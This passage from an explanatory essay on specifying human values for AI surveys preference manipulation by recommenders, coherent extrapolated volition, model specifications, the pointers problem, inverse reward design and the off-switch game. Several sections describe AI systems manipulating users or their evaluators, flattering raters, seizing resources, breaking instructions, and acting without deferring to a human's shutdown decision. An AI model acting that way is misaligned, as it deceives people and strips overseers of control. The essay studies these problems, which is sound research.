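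The choice matters most when the system can influence the answer. Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories, so his original self scores each showing at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one at +100. If the system shows him ten, and doing nothing scores zero, the totals are as follows.

| Whose judgement counts | Score for ten showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
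| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

A learner that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on every later one. Over three or more steps, it therefore scores higher by changing his preferences. The system has this incentive even without a specific goal of manipulating him, because his preferences are one more part of the world that affects its score. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems using reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective of this kind.

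RLHF for language models is closer to the last row of the table, because people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its score by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain sycophancy.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences removes the reward for converting him, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one even if he starts to change his mind. This scoring can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that scores by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one.

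Shortening the system's planning horizon has mixed effects. A system that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait attracts attention immediately and reduces trust only later, so a short horizon encourages it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. This guarantees that no version is worse off, but in Bob's case only doing nothing meets this condition.

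These are toy examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. But even a perfect solution to the planner-reward problem would not remove the difficulty, because their model already assumes that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. The mathematics can't resolve it either, because the same numbers can describe a conspiracy theorist or someone whose change of mind seems to be for the better.

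Forbidding all influence is not an option because, as Soares notes, any question a system asks its operators will affect them in some way. A superintelligence may be able to turn someone into a very wide range of people, and by doing so satisfy a very wide range of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even a system with the right reward function would gain by taking control away from a person who makes mistakes. They acknowledge that their model does not yet capture self-determination, which people may want for its own sake.

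### If people have no true values

All these problems seem to concern a hidden fact about what people really want. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of online essays, Charlie Steiner denies that there is such a fact. People are physical systems, and describing one as having preferences means choosing a simplified model of that system. Several models may fit equally well yet attribute different preferences to the same person. In the last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that this is true even for someone who knows the exact state of a person's brain, and that the models need not be competing guesses about one correct answer.

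He calls the usual view *Absolute Goodhart*. It treats a person's values as a tiny target that a value learner will almost certainly miss, with terrible results. His alternative, *Relative Goodhart*, compares one set of inferred values only with other sets. The two views agree in easy cases. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, and the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces, every sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. The views differ in extreme or unfamiliar situations, where models that imply the same preferences in ordinary life begin to imply different ones.

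For those situations, Steiner relies on *meta-preferences*, which here means preferences about how others should interpret one's preferences. The smoker may want others to treat the craving as an addiction and the wish to quit as the real preference. A value learner behaves badly if it models people in ways that go against their meta-preferences, resolves conflicts between models in ways they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense. Steiner considers it acceptable for people to want a particular interpretation without deeper justification.

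If there is no true utility function, matching it perfectly is meaningless, so a designer does not fail by missing it. Steiner describes the aim as landing somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that one could attribute to people. Specifying this larger target may also take less information, just as the lower bound in bits falls when people would be content with any outcome in a broad category.

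However, the proxy problem remains. Suppose there are a hundred acceptable interpretations of what people want. We can call one state of the world better than another if it ranks higher on all hundred. This gives a partial ordering, which is enough for one of Neth's conditions for harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem can also be applied to each interpretation separately. If clean air is valuable on all hundred but the proxy omits it, a maximiser may reduce clean air to its minimum and leave the world worse on every interpretation. Premise 4 therefore doesn't require true values, only that some outcomes are bad on every acceptable interpretation, as human extinction presumably is.

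On Steiner's view, it does not follow that the result will be terrible just because the system's objective differs from true utility. Where acceptable interpretations disagree, a system that follows one of them has not necessarily failed. He advises avoiding such cases by being conservative about pushing the world far from familiar conditions. This advice is seriously limited for superintelligence because, as a commenter on the last essay objected, sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

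The system also has to learn the meta-preferences, which requires evidence and a way of interpreting it. Optimisation can exploit errors in what it learns about them, as it can any other error. Steiner accepts that his approach is self-referential and says it is not a solution to alignment. The problems he leaves open include how a system could find people within its model of the world and how it could compare preferences across different ontologies. These are similar to the problems that Soares raised.

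Endorsement is not a sufficient test either, because a system can influence it. At the end of the example, Bob endorses what the system did to him, and he would probably endorse its interpretation of his preferences too. A requirement to interpret people in ways they would endorse must therefore also specify whose endorsement counts, at what time and after which influences. One candidate is the endorsement people would give if they knew more and had longer to think. Nobody can observe that directly, so a specification would have to refer to it without being able to list what people would endorse.

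## Referring to human values instead of spelling them out

A specification that refers to what people would endorse if they knew more could be short even if premise 1 is true, because the system would work out the content itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to a mathematical definition such as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". The definition fits on one line, but writing the number out in binary would take about 10^30 digits. If a system could work out what people want from such a reference, premise 2 would no longer follow from premise 1.

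Some proposals refer to human values by describing a procedure whose result counts as what people want. Others refer to those values in ordinary words and rely on the system to interpret the words correctly.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would therefore fulfill his request without helping him.

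Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this distinction to humanity as a whole. A superintelligence would carry out the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. Extra knowledge corrects mistakes like Fred's. Faster thought would let someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks find a simpler method they would prefer. The third condition covers desires that people reject in themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

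He uses three quantities to describe how much an extrapolation can be trusted. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as with a person who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and if it is long, they would find the result incomprehensible.

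The system acts only where many people's volitions agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

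The designers would supply the *dynamic*, the procedure that turns knowledge about people into a volition. The system would compute the rest, including models of people's minds and of how they would influence one another. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hopeless to write the dynamic as an ordinary program, so the designers would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. He also warns that a procedure called "volition-extrapolating" may not extrapolate anyone's volition. For example, someone could give that name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

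Many different procedures are more sensible than the potted plant, but a proxy can return in any part of them. The model of each person may only approximate their mind. A proxy can also return through the idealisation. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would need years of education before he could say how to program one. Yudkowsky expects that different versions of that education would lead Fred to write different programs, so a designer who chooses one version is also choosing among those programs.

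The system also has to combine people's volitions. Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote and suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If a clear preference counts as 1 and a muddled one as d, the majority wins only if d is more than one sixth. He does not propose a value for d, and any value the designers chose would decide some disputes.

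CEV can partly correct such mistakes, because the system should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, and the dynamic can rewrite itself. If idealised people objected to the value of d, the system could change it. But the initial dynamic determines who these idealised people are and how much their objections count, so an error in those parts could prevent its own correction.

It is also unclear how anyone would check the result. Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people do this unreliably and are too ready to interfere in others' lives. A superintelligence might extrapolate better, but if no one alive could understand its conclusions, no one could tell a correct extrapolation from a faulty one, and the specification would not be tractable in the sense of premise 1.

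### Defining utility by a simulated deliberation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discusses CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom supports it because he thinks today's designers may be wrong about morality, as earlier generations were, and a superintelligence would be better placed to find out what is right.

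He also considers telling the system to do whatever is morally right. This avoids modelling anyone's wishes, but the system must work out what the phrase means and what follows from it. The phrase refers to nothing if there are no moral facts, and even if there are, the system's account of what "morally right" means could still be a flawed proxy.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a version closer to personal preferences, which defines the utility of a world as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make a goal of this kind mathematically precise. He believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

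The designer starts with recordings of one person's brain, and an exhaustive search finds a mathematical model that explains them. The definition then describes an environment in which the modelled person has unlimited computing power and can reflect for centuries on what is good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the result as a utility function. In the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says it would more likely be a single number that the AI tries to maximise. The number can depend on the AI's behaviour because the modelled person can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and reward it accordingly.

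The AI only needs to reason about what this simulation would probably produce, without anyone running it, just as someone can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without working out the moves. People expect the simulated person to condemn torture, so an AI that can reason as well as they can should expect this too.

One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenges this inference. Suppose the designer replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the recordings that nobody can practically reverse. An exhaustive search could still recover the recordings in principle, so the definition refers to the same person and utility. But an AI that knew only this definition could not work out that torture is bad, so a reference can be exact and still give no guidance.

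Christiano suggests that the AI could learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. This is sensible, but in practice the AI would then depend on the same evidence as any other value learner, and would need assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. The brain model might provide more evidence, if the AI could find the preferences in it.

Other objections concern the deliberation itself. The simulated person might become resentful or mentally ill in isolation, amuse themselves and never start work, or change their values in ways the original person would reject. Christiano replies that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues. He concedes that their values might change in other ways, for example if learning that they existed only in a hypothetical situation made them care more about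 people in hypothetical situations.

Small risks add up over a long deliberation. A 0.1 percent chance per year of a harmful change in values would become a 39 percent chance over 500 years. Colleagues might catch such changes, but their own values might also change in the same way. This proposal doesn't need a formula for combining the wishes of humanity, because the simulated person can decide how to do that, but the outcome then depends on who that person is.

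The AI might also gain influence over the deliberation. If the simulated person examines the AI in order to score it, the AI has a reason to manipulate that person into giving it a high score with little effort. One participant in the discussion suggests that the simulation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside know how to examine it safely. Another danger is that the AI might seize resources that people need before it has worked out much about its goal. It would do this to get more computing power for working out the goal, and might discover too late that it was wrong. A participant answers that an AI able to work out that it should take control could probably also work out that it should do so without destruction.

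### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies now refer to human values in ordinary language in *model specifications*, documents that describe how a language model should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and a later version in December 2025. The document ranks instructions by their source, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 for its Claude models has about 23,000 words and relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules.

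Such a text is about 140 kilobytes, less than a third of the half-megabyte minimum in the earlier example. It can be this short because a model trained on human writing has already learned something about what words like "honest" and "harmful" mean.

Developers can use these documents in training in several ways. People can follow one when they compare answers to produce data for RLHF. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Developers can also train a model on the document itself or on examples generated from it.

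In each case, training rewards the model for agreeing with how raters, human or machine, interpret the document, so the raters' judgements become the proxy. If the raters tend to mistake confidence for accuracy, the model may learn to sound confident even though the document requires honesty.

A document in plain language also works as intended only if its reader is willing to follow it in good faith. *The technical alignment problem*, an online essay revised in January 2026, describes the circular problem this creates. If people already had an AI that wanted to do what they meant, they could tell it their aim. But to create one, they need code or a training process, which a computer will carry out literally. Goodhart's law then applies to the code or training process instead of the words.

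The documents also have gaps and conflicts. If a user asks for reassurance about a mistaken decision, principles of honesty and kindness may support different answers. Anthropic's 2025 study *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* generated many situations in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once, and tested twelve models from four developers on them. The models' behavior differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement predicted problems in the specifications, including direct contradictions and ambiguous wording.

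The researchers looked for conflicts, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter one. Some disagreement is also expected between companies that want their models to behave differently. But where the text leaves a choice open, the choice depends on something else, such as the raters' habits or patterns in the pretraining data. A longer document could settle more of these cases, but people would have to foresee the conflicts and agree on the answers, which is again the difficulty in premise 1. Anthropic has experimented with public input to a constitution, which makes the process more representative but leaves open how to combine people's answers.

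### Whether language models have made specification easier

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models should have changed minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He distinguishes between three achievements:

- A system may *understand* human values in a form that nobody can use, since it might lie or stay silent when asked about them.
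- It may provide a usable *function* that reveals, for any outcome people describe to it, roughly how good that outcome is.
- It may *care* about good outcomes and act to bring them about.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people, and always thought that making it care would be a further difficulty. His claim is about the usable function, and he cites passages in which MIRI writers described it as hard to obtain, mainly because human values are complex. For example, in a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

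GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that it could identify good and bad outcomes almost as well as an average person, at least in text, and that people could see its answers. A designer could therefore refer briefly to complex human values by writing a very short program that describes an outcome to a language model and prompts it to rate how good the outcome is. A 2017 Arbital page that Barnett quotes had already suggested that a function able to *learn* people's values from evidence might be much simpler than the values themselves. It also said that every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

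Barnett argues that the standard of an average person's judgement, which may seem too low for a superintelligence, comes from MIRI's own examples. The Outcome Pump story is about judgements its user could already make, such as preferring a mother who is safe to one who is badly burned. He regards CEV as an ideal to hope for, not as the minimum needed to avoid extinction.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of, and that the difficulty is shaping what it prefers. He thinks complexity matters because instilling any preference is already unreliable, and a complicated one is harder to instil than a simple one. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of a working machine but bring it no closer to working. In his view, even a perfect black box for evaluating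 outcomes would not be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue the outcomes the box rates highest.

This reply does not refute Barnett's narrower claim, which would hold even if an AI did not care about the function. Much of their disagreement is about what MIRI writers meant years earlier, which has little bearing on how hard specification is now. It matters more whether a judge like GPT-4 could serve as the objective of a much more capable system.

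One critic points out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short program that refers to human values, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others reply that a language model has advantages over a stranger, because it could be part of the AI it judges, follow the AI's reasoning and keep up with it. These advantages would remove many practical obstacles, but they might also make the judge easier for the AI to influence.

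Another reply is that a better model of the world makes everything easier to refer to, including goals that nobody wants. Suppose training favours simple goals, with each extra bit halving a goal's probability. If human welfare takes 1,000 bits to specify and a harmful goal that fits the training data equally well takes 990, the harmful goal is about a thousand times more likely. If better understanding reduces these figures to 20 and 10 bits, the ratio stays the same. Better understanding helps only if it makes the right goal simpler relative to competing goals. It might, but the quality of GPT-4's answers does not show that it has.

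### Cases chosen to score well

The judge also has to stay reliable when a system searches for its mistakes. In a discussion in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one contributor accepts that GPT-4 typically carried out instructions as intended, but expects this to stop once a system is powerful enough to get better feedback by deceiving its raters.

The argument does not require deception. Suppose a judge badly overrates one plan in ten thousand. It will rarely mislead someone who asks about a plan they already have in mind, but it could mislead an optimiser nearly every time if its highest ratings are among the mistaken ones, as with the thin spikes that Cross and colleagues add to an accurate proxy.

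Yudkowsky notes that the function also has to exist physically. If it is a person who presses a button, a system that learns what controls the button may find that it can drug the person or have a robot press it. A capable system might similarly try to manipulate a language model used as a judge. Barnett is more optimistic and expects supervisors to stay in control, because evaluating a plan tends to be easier than producing one and because they can use other AI tools that have no goals of their own.

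An imperfect judge may be tolerable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that image classifiers make mistakes people would not, especially on *adversarial examples*, pictures altered to fool them. Classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data. AI motivations that differ from human ones might similarly be good enough. But the essay also says that if AIs are smarter than humans and have strange motives, relying on them to refuse opportunities for power is extremely dangerous. The comparison with classifiers favours the imperfect judge partly because most pictures come from people who are not trying to fool the classifier, whereas an optimiser selects plans for their scores.

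### What would count as evidence

Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He also expected that AIs in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. A year later he restated his view more broadly, saying that language models usually follow instructions as users intend instead of taking them to a literal extreme.

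Later evidence supports the claim about judgement better than the claim about conduct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly judged that the attack was unethical, but carried it out anyway. One incident doesn't contradict a claim about what models *usually* do, but ImpossibleBench found that some models broke explicit instructions in more than half of the tasks in certain settings.

Yudkowsky expects models to understand people well, so better answers to moral questions do not count against his position. One defender of this position would consider GPT-4 major good news if someone showed a specific way to use it to solve part of the problem. A working method would therefore be better evidence than a high score on an ethics test.

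The two sides have no agreed test for whether a system prefers something or only predicts it. Some participants argue that successfully changing a model's behaviour, for instance by making it less sycophantic, is evidence of control over its motives. They ask what observation could justify calling the new behaviour mere prediction. A sceptic answers that he would accept that an exact emulation of a human brain had preferences, but he doubts that systems well below human ability have them in the relevant sense. By that standard, hardly any experiment with a 2023 model could have been reassuring.

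*The technical alignment problem* gives a different reason for caution about extending today's successes. It attributes language models' common sense mainly to their imitation of human writing. Systems that rely more on reinforcement learning find their own solutions, and a clever solution nobody thought of cannot be distinguished in principle from a loophole. The essay also argues that pure imitation limits what a system can discover beyond human knowledge. If so, the systems that best follow references to human values may not be the ones people want for superhuman work. The distinction is becoming less sharp because developers now combine imitation with extensive reinforcement learning.

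### The pointers problem

A reference can also fail because the thing it refers to is missing from the system's model of the world. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. In statistical terms, these are *latent variables* in a person's own model of the world.

Let M be the person's model, Z the latent variables they care about and u the value they place on them. The person judges an action a by

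E_M[u(Z) | a],

the value they expect from it according to M. A superintelligence has a more accurate model, M′. If it maximises the person's expectation as it stands, it acts on all of the person's mistakes. If it uses M′ instead, it first has to find something in M′ that corresponds to Z, and there may be nothing that does.

A physician in 1700 might want to keep a patient's four humours in balance, but modern medicine has no humours. A system might take the physician to mean the patient's health, or it might take the words literally and adjust the amounts of blood and bile. Under the literal interpretation, draining blood from a sick patient could count as success. Most people would choose the first interpretation because they assume the physician cared about balance for the sake of health. That assumption is about the physician's reasons, so it does not follow from medical knowledge,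 however accurate that knowledge is.

*The Pointers Problem*, a later post, separates several versions of the difficulty. One of them, the *compressed pointer* problem, applies directly to short specifications. It is the problem of how a small amount of information can point at human values so that the system does its best to learn them in an appropriate way. The post distinguishes this from *ontology mismatch*, in which the system has the exact values but cannot use them because they are expressed in terms of a different model. The diamond-maximiser that stopped finding carbon atoms had an ontology mismatch. A system that successfully learned human values could still have one, so solving the compressed pointer problem does not solve ontology mismatch.

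### Natural abstractions

The pointers problem would be much easier if people and AI systems divided up the world in similar ways. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many kinds of mind, including human minds and the AIs people are likely to build, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of trees, which an alien studying the Earth would probably also recognize as a group. If "person" and "harm" were natural in the same way, each word could mean nearly the same thing to a designer and an AI system.

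The hypothesis may hold better for some concepts than for others. Someone from 500 years ago would have no concept of voltage, and a superintelligence may have concepts for biology or minds that people lack. Concepts may also depend on the mind that uses them. Love and laughter may be less natural for a system without the brain circuits behind them, and *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem. A concept such as "easy to understand" partly describes how much effort a particular kind of thinker needs to understand something. This would make specification harder, because designers need these concepts more than they need "tree" or "electron".

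The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers studying the inside of neural networks have found patterns of activity, called *features*, some of which correspond to recognisable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Many others remain uninterpretable. They may reflect alien concepts, or researchers may not yet have the right tools to read them. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for alien concepts in at least one case. They found that adversarial examples often exploit patterns in images that people do not notice and that are not part of the human concept, but that do help classifiers predict the correct label.

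Training on human writing strongly favors representing human concepts, even if those concepts are unnatural for language models. The models' competent use of moral language suggests that they represent many of these concepts. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, which is supposed to hold even for minds that did not learn from people. A model could also use human concepts to predict what people will write but use other concepts in its own planning.

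Training may not select a concept even if humans and the AI share it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* illustrates this with a simplified chatbot that contains a *critic*, which learns to predict human ratings from the chatbot's internal reasoning. The chatbot gives the answers that the critic predicts will be rated highest. Designers hope the critic will learn to favour honesty, meaning answers that match what the chatbot believes. But the chatbot also keeps track of what the rater believes, and comparing an answer with those beliefs is about as simple as comparing it with its own. If the rater is wrong about 5 claims in every 100, an honest chatbot loses marks on those 5, while one that repeats the rater's beliefs loses none. Training therefore favours the second chatbot, although both concepts were available.

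The critic in this example learns its values from scratch. Today's language models instead begin with human-like habits of reasoning, and *What Values May an AI Learn?* attributes much of their good behaviour to those habits. According to the essay, a concept like helpfulness is probably not extremely complex for an AI, but it is quite plausible that a critic would instead learn a patchwork of patterns that happened to predict ratings and matched no human concept. Such a patchwork could agree with "helpful" throughout training and depart from it in untested situations, including those in which a system first became able to take control from people.

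## Leaving the objective uncertain and correcting it over time

Premise 4 concerns a *fixed* proxy. A designer can try to avoid one by having the system treat its objective as a best guess about what people want, and revise that guess as people react to what it does. An error in the first version would then matter less, provided the system detected it in time.

Uncertainty about the objective doesn't change a system's behaviour by itself. Suppose a system gives equal probability to two reward functions, one that scores a plan +10 and one that scores it −4. If it maximises expected reward, it treats the plan exactly like one that is certainly worth +3. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that this equivalence assumes the system can't learn more about its reward. Uncertainty can therefore improve safety if the system can still learn, or if it avoids options on which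 the candidate reward functions disagree.

### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a cautious system of this kind. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for Rob, a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so her function gives lava an arbitrary score. If Rob later came across lava and followed the function literally, it might drive straight in.

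Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the light of the environment she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the set of weights Alice wrote and w\* the set that would express what she wants, then

P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the true value, by w\*, of the behaviour that w produces in training, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w\*. Because the training environment contains no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. Alice's function therefore reveals nothing about how she feels about lava, even if it happens to give lava a weight of zero.

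Averaging would discard this information. If lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, its average value is 0, so the robot would take a short cut across it. The researchers instead had the robot choose the route with the best result under the worst of the candidate rewards. Crossing lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round.

The experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. In the harder versions, a robot using the method received 50 raw numbers for each square and had no built-in category for lava, but it still entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into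 dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case also requires the designer to specify a reference point, because a reward is only better or worse relative to something else. If the designer makes one option the reference point, the robot will choose it unless another option beats it under every candidate reward. In the experiments, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

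A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. This is a serious drawback for superintelligence, since much of its appeal lies in plans that nobody has seen before. Caution fails too if all the candidate rewards share an error. For example, if they all ignore air quality, none will penalize a plan for ruining the air, and the robot will have no reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, and later work developed this idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps their assumption about how designers choose proxies, and requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes policies that favour states where the candidate rewards vary little. Questions could reveal that the pot of gold is good, but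 they can't correct an omission shared by every candidate reward unless the designer also enlarges the set of candidates.

### Two players with one reward

An *assistance game* makes learning what the human wants part of the system's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version played by a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible value. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

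This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. The robot learns to satisfy the human's wants rather than adopt them. If it sees someone reach for coffee, it learns to fetch coffee for them instead of wanting coffee itself. The human also has a reason to teach, for example by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, which an expert making coffee efficiently may never do.

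The paper illustrates teaching with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

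The gain depends on both players understanding the signal the same way. A robot that expects a lesson could misread someone who is just making what they need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to handle such coordination problems, which their definition of the best pair of strategies leaves out.

### The off-switch game

The best-known application of this approach concerns shutdown. A system with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what the action is worth to the human.

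Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes approves the action only when it is worth +1, so deferring is worth 0.6 on average. The robot gains by leaving the off switch in place because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking.

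Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is even slightly unsure whether its proposed action is good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a small rate of human error can then outweigh it.

| Chance that the action is good | Human error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
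|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 2% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.572 |
| 99% | 0% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.9698 |

In the last row, the robot acts without permission because it expects the human to block a good action about 2 percent of the time, and the expected loss from this is slightly larger than the expected benefit of the human blocking a bad action. With these payoffs, a robot that is 99 percent confident that its action is good defers only if the human errs less than about 1.98 percent of the time, while one that is 60 percent confident still defers at an error rate of 40 percent.

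For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from someone whose decisions respond to the action's value. The second is the loss from overruling if it happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

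A designer could make the robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is worrying for systems with a very wide range of options.

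### Why a confident machine may stop deferring

Suppose the human in the last row of the table refuses. By Bayes' rule, the robot now assigns a probability of about 67 percent to the action being good and the refusal being a mistake. The average value of acting is still slightly above zero, so even after taking the refusal into account, the robot would act if it could.

Arbital calls the general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that has learned everything it can from people may still be uncertain about what they want, but nothing more they could tell it would change its choice. It then maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible and gains nothing by letting anyone stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a related limitation of their model, which assumes the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. A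 robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

If the machine's conclusions are right, it will do roughly what people want. The danger is that its conclusions are wrong. In an assistance game, the machine revises its estimate of θ but not its prior or its rule for interpreting what people do. The prior and the rule determine what it concludes from any evidence, so together they act as a fixed specification, and errors in them can persist however much the machine learns.

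Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) allows the machine's reward function to differ from the human's, because the first version of an advanced system may contain mistakes and people should still be able to redirect it. Suppose a programming error causes every reward function the machine considers possible to assign +1 to a harmful action. The machine would then regard any refusal as a mistake. If it expects the human to err 2 percent of the time, it values deferring at 0.98 and acting at 1, so it acts without deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that deferring is never optimal for a machine that has no uncertainty and faces a human who sometimes errs, because the human will sometimes choose the worse option.

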